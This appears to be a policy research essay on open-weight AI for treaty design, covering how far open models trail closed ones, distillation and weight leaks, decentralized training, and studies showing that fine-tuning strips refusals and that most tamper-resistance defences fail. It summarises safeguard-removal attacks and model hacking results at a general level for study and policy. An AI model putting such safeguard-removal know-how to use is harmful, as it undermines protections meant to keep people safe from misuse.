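In late November 2026, Epoch's list of its work on open models had no lag measurement newer than the hacking index of 16 October. None of these results covers biology, so they don't show how far open-weight models trail closed ones at helping someone make a pathogen. AISI says its hacking tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

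### Public and private benchmarks

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind the closed frontier on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Anyone can look up the questions in a public test, while the makers of private tests keep them secret so that developers can't train on them. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This conflicts with the steady narrowing that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

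The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train harder for the public tests. Epoch considers this plausible and says its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Closed developers also train for these tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, reports that many AI companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai probably cares a little more about benchmark scores than OpenAI or Anthropic, because they directly affect its share price.

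Private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's model through an outside host instead of the developer's own servers, and the score drops if the host has set the model up badly. OpenAI had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models. All the tests of general reasoning in the comparison were also private, so some of the difference between the gaps on private and public tests may come from the subject tested rather than from secrecy.

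If training for the test is the main cause, the real lag is closer to eight months than to five, and it may be longer in ordinary work, which is unlike any benchmark. Bad hosting alone could hardly explain a difference of several months, since testers compare hosts. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide for a treaty on misuse, although AISI's own hacking tasks showed a lag of only four to seven months.

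### Why open developers catch up so quickly

The short lags are surprising given the difference in resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Better algorithms let a smaller budget go further each year, but richer companies can use them too.

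The size of the lag depends partly on how people count it. They start at a closed model's release, and by then the model may have existed for months. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases its models within days, and this is the largest single reason Chinese companies seem so close. Adding 114 days to Epoch's four months would give a lag of almost eight months from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues object that long release delays are not new, so the delays can't explain why open models now catch up faster than before.

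The delay before a closed model's release makes little difference to a treaty against misuse, because criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. But a treaty on frontier models has to count unreleased ones, because a company can already use them for its own research.

Developers who trail the frontier also learn from what others release and publish. OpenAI's release of o1-preview showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering does much better on hard problems. OpenAI kept the details private, but just knowing that something works spares competitors many failed experiments. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a paper describing how it had trained the model.

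Skilled staff and purchased training materials also help Chinese developers. Z.ai has close ties to Tsinghua University, which supplies it with some of China's best computer scientists. American data companies reportedly sell Chinese developers training environments, collections of practice tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, simply by training it longer on more tasks and more kinds of task.

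### The dispute over distillation

The most contested explanation is distillation, which means training a cheaper imitation of a model on that model's answers. Closed developers accuse competitors of doing this secretly and on a large scale. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation among the reasons no advance stays secret for long.

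The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at exploits than at other tasks. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, and a student model can't learn from answers that its teacher refuses to give. But there are also explanations that don't involve distillation. For instance, Moonshot may have put little effort into the model's hacking ability.

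Interconnects, by contrast, argues that distillation is not the major factor. Copying a closed model's answers doesn't give a company the practice tasks, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the skill to combine them well, all of which Z.ai credits for its progress. The newsletter concedes that researchers have found simple ways to extract a closed model's hidden reasoning, and that Chinese companies could certainly use them at scale. It asks why American companies have sought their government's help instead of fixing the vulnerability faster.

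A hundred thousand answers could improve a particular skill, even though they are a tiny amount of text beside the trillions of words in a model's basic training. When DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models in January 2025, it used about 800,000 examples, and the small models became much better at mathematics. Distillation of the kind described in the accusations therefore works, but it is less likely to explain why a model beats the ones it allegedly learned from, as GLM-5.3 did on CyberGym if Z.ai's figure is right.

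Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, the lag should grow when closed developers withhold their best models from the public. Epoch's October index showed a longer lag than AISI's short tasks did in July, which would fit that prediction, but the two used different tests. Results from one more model generation would be better evidence.

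### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up. The known leaks have come from people with permission to hold the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A year later an employee at one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model, though neither leaked model was the most capable of its time.

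If someone published the stolen weights of a leading closed model, Epoch's lag would immediately fall to almost nothing. A secret theft would not change the figure, because Epoch can only count models it knows about. The lag therefore measures what the public can download, and a well-organised criminal group or an intelligence service might have a more capable model.

Nobody in this debate has estimated how much each route contributes. The evidence supports at most a ranking: early release and published methods clearly matter, distillation probably helps with some skills, and theft has so far played little visible part. Estimates would be useful because governments can do more about some routes than others. They can require companies to guard their weights and watch for suspicious accounts, but they can't undo the spread of methods that have already been published.

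### What a lag cannot show

How far an open model trails closed ones doesn't show whether it is dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, but Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but not yet sent them to users, so the model could work out each flaw from its fix.

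Kimi K3 was far behind the American models, but it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If that were its true success rate and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried seven times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, whereas those on a real network might notice the first failure. Still, an average of 17 steps out of 32 is not very reassuring when an attacker needs only one complete success. In biology, even a small gap between open and closed models may not be very worrying, if the best closed model gives a novice no useful help.

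Past lags also can't show that companies will keep publishing their models' weights, and if every leading open-weight developer stopped, the lag would grow by a day every day. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B as a download, but Epoch's table lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a service. The same is true of Alibaba's largest Qwen model. Z.ai initially withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 so that selected security companies could test it.

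## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

Researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably holds once an attacker has a model's weights. A small amount of further training removes refusals, and the methods meant to prevent this mostly slow the attacker down. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works much better, but only for some kinds of danger.

For a misuse treaty, governments have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads it can have that version.

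### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires its knowledge and its tendency to refuse harmful requests at different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, programming and law. In a second, much shorter stage, the developer trains it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The second stage therefore leaves the knowledge in place and mostly changes when the model uses it.

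*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that calls such a change a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. More training on tasks that need a hidden ability quickly brings it back. An attacker therefore only has to undo the model's habit of refusing, without teaching it anything about weapons or hacking.

Fine-tuning can even weaken a model's safety training by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that this can happen when the fine-tuning is harmless, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues recount in *A Few Steps Further* (2026). A company that tunes a model on its own customer-service records may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. Standard evaluations often miss the change, according to Özcan and colleagues.

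A developer can also publish a separate program that filters requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model can simply leave it out.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine kinds of tampering could reduce refusals in 21 open-weight models. An automatic judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the most damaging version, but they counted only versions that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it of little use to an attacker even if it complied with every request.

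Each of the 21 models had at least one weakness that pushed its score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. One of these, a chat model from Mistral, scored 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it, so its safeguards were already weak.

Larger models resisted attack no better in preliminary tests. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion under the same kind of attack. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the leading open models are even larger, but the results give no reason to expect that size will protect them. The scores measure only how useful an answer looks, and nobody checked whether a person could have carried out the instructions.

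### Training models to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one of the best-known remedies in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). While training the safeguard, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack failed. If real attacks failed too, developers could publish the weights and every copy would keep the safeguard.

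This defence held up badly when other people tested it. In late 2024, a group led by Qi repeated the attacks on it and one other defence. According to Zloczower and colleagues, small changes such as a different random seed or different training software were enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed only determines things like the order in which a model sees its training examples. A safeguard that depends on the seed offers little protection, because an attacker can try again with a different one.

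The defence also makes the model less capable. Hossain and colleagues tested a model that Tamirisa's group had published, and found that the defence lowered the worst score after tampering from 0.88 to 0.76. But before anyone attacked it, the defended model got only 18% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain's group rebuilt the defence on three models, it helped slightly with one and not at all with the other two.

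Other defences have a similar history. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that the best of these defences usually hold for only several hundred training steps when other groups test them. A step is one adjustment of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.

Zloczower's group strengthened the attack in the simplest way, by running it for longer. They first surveyed fifteen recent defences and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Others let it learn, but link harmful behaviour to general ability so that an attacker who makes the model obedient also makes it useless. Both strategies rely on assumptions about the attacker, for instance that the attack will be short or will change the weights only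 a little, and nothing holds an attacker to those assumptions after release.

They then applied six of the defences to four open models and attacked each combination at three training intensities, for a total of 72 runs of more than 3,000 steps each. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the smallest rise was only 0.02. The defences made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

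A defence did hold in one case, keeping the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model started with an accuracy of 43% on general questions, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. On a different model, the same defence let harmfulness rise, but accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, barely better than guessing, so an attacker would have gained little.

Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, and all four models were small, so the exact figures could shift in a repeat. The direction is more convincing because it was the same every time. The attack was simple and not tailored to any particular defence, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

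Defences of this kind may still be useful against accidents. Hossain's group found that one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 in a much milder attack, in which only a small share of the training examples were harmful. The same defence failed against the full attack, but the milder one is closer to the situation of a company that tunes a model on carelessly chosen data.

The developer's main disadvantage is having to move first. Any defence has to be final on the day of release, and the attacker can then study it at leisure and decide how long to train the model.

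### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning brings back knowledge that a model still has, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on the full collection of text and others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents related to dangerous biology.

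The stricter filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a long list. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so the extra computation would not deter a large developer.

To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers tested the models' knowledge with fairly harmless questions on closely related topics. The filtered models did far worse on these questions than the unfiltered model, and no better than chance on one of the two question formats. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

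The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of biology text. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end. By the researchers' comparison, earlier methods had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the best safeguard they had added after pretraining.

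Even so, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect a shortage of good training material to hold attackers back more than the computing would. The research data and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and only an expert could write a truly dangerous equivalent. This would be a serious obstacle for a lone novice, but much less of one for a well-funded group that already employs biologists.

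When the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, largely prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful topics. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers point out that a model helps less in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper could also read it. That is true for a short factual question, but less so if the paper takes years of training to understand.

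Filtering training data works for facts but apparently not for behaviour. When other groups removed toxic and generally harmful text, it was not consistently harder to make their models produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that insulting people or complying with a request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. But the details of a laboratory technique appear in only a few documents, which a filter can find. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also worked less well for very narrow scientific topics than for whole fields.

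Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. Most of the knowledge needed to exploit security flaws is also needed to find and repair them, so removing all of it would leave a developer with a poor programming assistant. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Filtering therefore has the least to offer against hacking, which is currently governments' main reason to worry because it is where open models have produced the most alarming results so far.

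The biology result may also not hold for the best models. O'Brien's models were small, handled only text, and had no training as chatbots. The researchers stopped once their unfiltered model got half the biology questions right, and they tested biology knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might need a more thorough filter or work out some of the missing facts from harmless text. The researchers also added false information about biology to the training data to try to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore, but this brought no clear benefit.

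### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a more pessimistic approach before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and measured what those attackers would gain. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

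The researchers made one version of the model by removing only its refusals. This version declined almost none of the harmful requests, and they found that removing the refusals did not reduce its general ability. They trained other versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. Comparing the versions helps separate abilities the refusals had hidden from those the further training added.

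Biology scores rose considerably. On a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the version trained for biology beat the human experts. This version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

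Hacking scores hardly changed. The released model had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training improved its results on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures had little to do with security and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas.

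Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk by comparing the altered gpt-oss with models that people could already use:

| Compared with | Result for gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model, on OpenAI's own biology tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the rest |
| o3, on tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio | About equal |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | 3 to 5 points ahead |
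| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, on OpenAI's biology tests | Generally ahead, sometimes within the margin of error |
| o3, on hacking tests | Equal or behind |

OpenAI had rated o3 below the level it calls High, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public, but would not advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

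OpenAI had an interest in that answer, though it brought in outside evaluators. The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the other models the same training. A more serious problem is that each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. A treaty that limited only the risk added by each new model would permit every one of them.

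The hacking results are also specific to a 2025 model, which failed on every simulated network. GLM-5.3 has since shown far more skill, turning security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Other developers were slow to test their models with adversarial fine-tuning. As of 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of published results from such tests before release for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

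### What a cap on fine-tuning can detect

Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and it can add ability that the model lacked. A treaty has to treat these two effects differently because they can require very different amounts of computing. By the same rule of thumb as for Llama, fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on ten million tokens takes about:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The MIRI draft caps fine-tuning at 10^23 FLOP, about 24,000 times what fine-tuning on ten million tokens would take. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register under that draft, could do that fine-tuning in about nine minutes at half their peak speed. Ten million tokens is also a generous estimate, since Hossain and colleagues used only a few dozen examples to attack the 70-billion-weight version of Llama.

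Adding knowledge takes more computation, but not necessarily enough to be noticed. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a model ten times the size on the same amount of text would take ten times as much computation, which is still far below the cap.

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker operates on a different scale. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million covers 500,000 hours of H100 time. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the table uses 10% to 50% of peak speed.

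| Training | FLOP | Compared with a cap of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 24,000 times below |
| 6.9 billion weights, 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 | 8,000 times below |
| 70 billion weights, 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^20 | 780 times below |
| $1 million of rented H100s | 1.8 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 | 2 to 9 times above |

A group that spent the whole million would break the cap. It would also need a cluster large enough for governments to find, since the same work would take about three and a half years on sixteen chips. Governments can therefore use a compute cap to catch some serious attempts to make a published model more capable.

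Monitoring computing use cannot catch the removal of refusals, which takes no more computing than much ordinary work. Most attackers don't even need to remove them, because other people have already published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled. Governments would do better to assume that every open-weight model will lose its refusals, and to test it without them before release. Wallace and colleagues have shown that a developer can run such tests.

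Between these extremes, a group might add useful knowledge to a model with a few good documents and a modest number of chips. Connecting a model to a web browser or hacking software can make it more capable without any training, so a treaty would have no training computation to count. The cap would cover only the largest efforts, and nobody has measured how much of the gain an attacker could get with smaller ones.

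### Whether filtering gives control back to the developer

A treaty could require developers to filter the most dangerous biology out of their training data as a condition of publishing weights. Developers control that data and must choose it before anyone can download the model. The effect of filtering would also last longer than that of any refusal training. Filtering accounts for less than 1% of the computing cost, so few companies could say they can't afford it.

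Such a rule would work only if inspectors could check compliance. Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Inspectors could test the finished model by trying to fine-tune the filtered knowledge back in, which is cheap. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company prove how it trained a model without revealing its data.

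The parties would also have to agree on how much to remove. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology collections. Yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing nearly every document about it, so this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it shows that a company could truthfully say it had filtered its data and still publish a model that does well on the subject.

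Instead of filtering, a developer could publish only part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without its help. Running a model this way is slow because the two parts must constantly exchange data, and Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. The developer could also keep control by encrypting the published weights, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight model. Casper and colleagues see such arrangements mainly as steps toward full publication that let the developer first watch how people use the model.

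Filtering fails if another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model, because an attacker can download that model instead of repairing the filtered one. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between developers in 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then released an update to its open-weight model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, and anyone could download it with few restrictions. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but Anthropic's caution could not have prevented R1's release either way.

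A treaty that relied on filtering would therefore need to cover every developer able to train a model at the dangerous level, including those in countries that had not signed. It would also come too late for any unfiltered model that people had already downloaded.

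## What decentralized networks can train

Small companies and volunteers have trained language models over ordinary internet connections. Their largest run took roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of 2025, far too little to undermine a treaty that covers only frontier models. It is a bigger problem for a treaty with low limits, because it reached almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would forbid training.

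### Why training normally needs fast links

At each training step, the software processes a batch of text and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the model's errors. Together, these changes are called the gradient. To save time, developers put copies of the model on many machines and give each machine part of the batch. The machines average their gradients before updating their weights, so all the copies stay identical.

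A gradient has one number for every weight, so at every training step each machine sends and receives about as much data as the whole model contains. Connections in data centres are fast enough for this. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower than the links between machines in a data centre.

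Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. If each number takes 32 bits and every machine sends and receives one full set per step, the exchange takes:

(2 × 671 billion × 32 bits) / (60 million bits per second) ≈ 8 days per step

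8 days × 235,000 steps ≈ 5,000 years

If the machines could wait no more than ten minutes per step, the largest model they could train would have about 600 million weights. This estimate counts only the time spent moving data.

Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine fails, because the others have to wait for its gradient. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta's engineers could replace the broken part and restart from a saved copy. In a network of strangers' computers, where somebody leaves every few minutes, the run would be restarting most of the time.

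### How to train over slow links

The most important method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It lets each machine work alone for long periods:

1. All the machines start with the same weights.
2. Each one trains its own copy on its own text for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each one sends the difference between its old and new weights.
4. The machines average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again.

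The fourth step is slightly more complicated than plain averaging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, explains that the method treats the average difference as a gradient and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the machines send 500 times less data with a small loss of quality, which would reduce Epoch's 5,000 years to ten.

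The copies drift apart while they train alone, and the loss grows as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a third, according to Epoch AI. Epoch extends this to 10,000 machines, which is about 4.4 eightfold increases:

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A network of that size would need roughly six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on anything like 10,000 machines, so the real figure could be quite different.

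Machines can also compress what they send. In the system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, each machine divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 14 bits, two for a rounded value and twelve for its position:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The machine keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update, so a small change that recurs is eventually sent. These machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, which together with the compression cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold. By simple division, that would reduce Epoch's 5,000 years to a little over one. This estimate is somewhat too low, because each machine also has to download all the others' updates.

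Networks can also save time by sending data while the chips keep working. A later version of DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time in the background. This would have helped INTELLECT-1, an early decentralized model, whose machines trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging data.

All these methods still require each participant to hold a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, while the best gaming cards have around 32 gigabytes of memory. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, therefore splits the model across machines. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, passes its results to a machine with the next layers, and later receives corrections back from it. Larger models suit this arrangement better, because doubling a model's width doubles the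 data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation. Pluralis also compresses this data about 100-fold.

Pluralis hopes to train models that nobody can copy, since no participant needs the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without the full weights ever being in one place. Such a model would not be open-weight, so its misuse might be easier to control than that of a published model, but no single company could switch it off.

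Reinforcement learning, which comes late in a model's training, is the easiest kind of training to spread across many machines. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program marks them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. The machines that write answers don't have to communicate with each other, and they can use weights that are two to five steps out of date. In the INTELLECT-2 reinforcement learning run, the machines writing answers did four times as much computation as those adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI.

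Google works on these methods for a different reason. In the very large clusters that frontier developers want to build, some chip will nearly always be broken. The Google team simulated a run on 2.4 million chips and found that only 40% of the cluster's time went into useful work when all the chips had to stay in step. Dividing them into 16 groups that worked independently raised this to 86%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Those links are at least thirty times faster than a home connection, but the methods are public and hobbyists can adapt them. The MIRI draft's limits on such research would make companies give up research they want for ordinary engineering reasons.

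### The runs so far

In an experiment from 2021 that *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes, volunteers with consumer hardware trained a model in 22 days. Eight data-centre chips of the time would have needed over three months. Later runs have been much larger:

| Run | Size | Training computation | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s |
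| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | More than 800 machines |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens | About 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone with at least eight B200s, a recent data-centre chip |
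| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Pluralis, and contributors with mostly consumer cards |

The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant come from the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Pluralis trained two similar models in 2025, one of them with volunteers.

INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as one would expect from the computation used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that it would score around 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained with similar computation at about the same time. GPT-5 scores 150. Lidin and colleagues tested several decentralized models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly more than the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B,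 which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

Covenant-72B therefore shows that a decentralized network can train a fairly large model without ruining its performance. But LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023, so the best decentralized model of March 2026 had only caught up with a model almost three years older, and it was still behind LLaMA-2 on some tests of common sense. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2, another open model of similar size trained in a conventional cluster.

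A rival company disputes Covenant's record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 over connections of one gigabit per second. The number of weights alone doesn't show which run used more computation, because that also depends on the amount of training text. 0G Labs says it is training the model again in public and will publish the weights and intermediate versions, which would let others check the claim.

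Most of these decentralized runs used data-centre hardware rather than home computers. Covenant AI paid its participants through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 took part in all, with an average of 17 contributing at any one time. Each used eight B200s, which have more computing power and memory than sixteen H100s, so the MIRI draft would have required every participant to register.

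Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, came closest to a volunteer project. About 330 outside machines took part, roughly 60 at a time, and they joined or left more than 1,200 times without lasting damage to the training. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

Even in this run, hobbyists contributed less than the headline suggests. Many of the outside machines were probably servers, because their median system memory was 504 gigabytes, far more than a gaming computer has. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model entirely on its own hardware and kept four of its machines in each stage in between. If those machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing power. The whole network had about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

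### Whether decentralized runs can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year but were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends held, decentralized runs would gain a factor of four on the frontier each year:

4^t = 1,000, so t = ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years

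Epoch gives five and a half years, presumably because it used unrounded figures. That would put the crossing in 2031, but Epoch does not expect it that soon because it doubts that decentralized developers can get enough chips.

The runs since then support that doubt. INTELLECT-1 was finished by December 2024 and Covenant-72B by March 2026. The second used eight times as much compute, so the record grew about fivefold a year, no faster than frontier training runs. At twentyfold a year, those 15 months would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one rich sponsor could fund a much larger run. But the twentyfold average is high largely because it starts from the tiny experiments of 2020, and runs that small can grow at rates that large ones can't sustain.

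Epoch's estimate of the speed of Covenant's network also looks too high. Epoch put it at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. Lidin and colleagues later reported that an average of 17 participants together processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, which comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. Epoch's remark that networks could grow thirtyfold by matching folding@home implies nearly the same speed. The largest data centres were therefore probably about 4,000 times faster than Covenant's network.

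Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. This comparison is optimistic because Folding@home reached its peak early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help, and its computers worked on separate simulations that needed little communication. With Epoch's sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 machines, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre.

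Interest in volunteer AI training has been much smaller so far. Avraham and colleagues counted only 612 internet addresses from which people tried to join Pluralis-8B, though the run was usually full, which may have discouraged others.

Paying contributors might attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Bitcoin pays its miners, and its network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train language models, but Epoch AI estimates that the same money would buy a site able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Much Bitcoin mining takes place at large commercial sites that use a lot of electricity. An AI network built the same way would have many owners, but its sites would be fairly easy to find.

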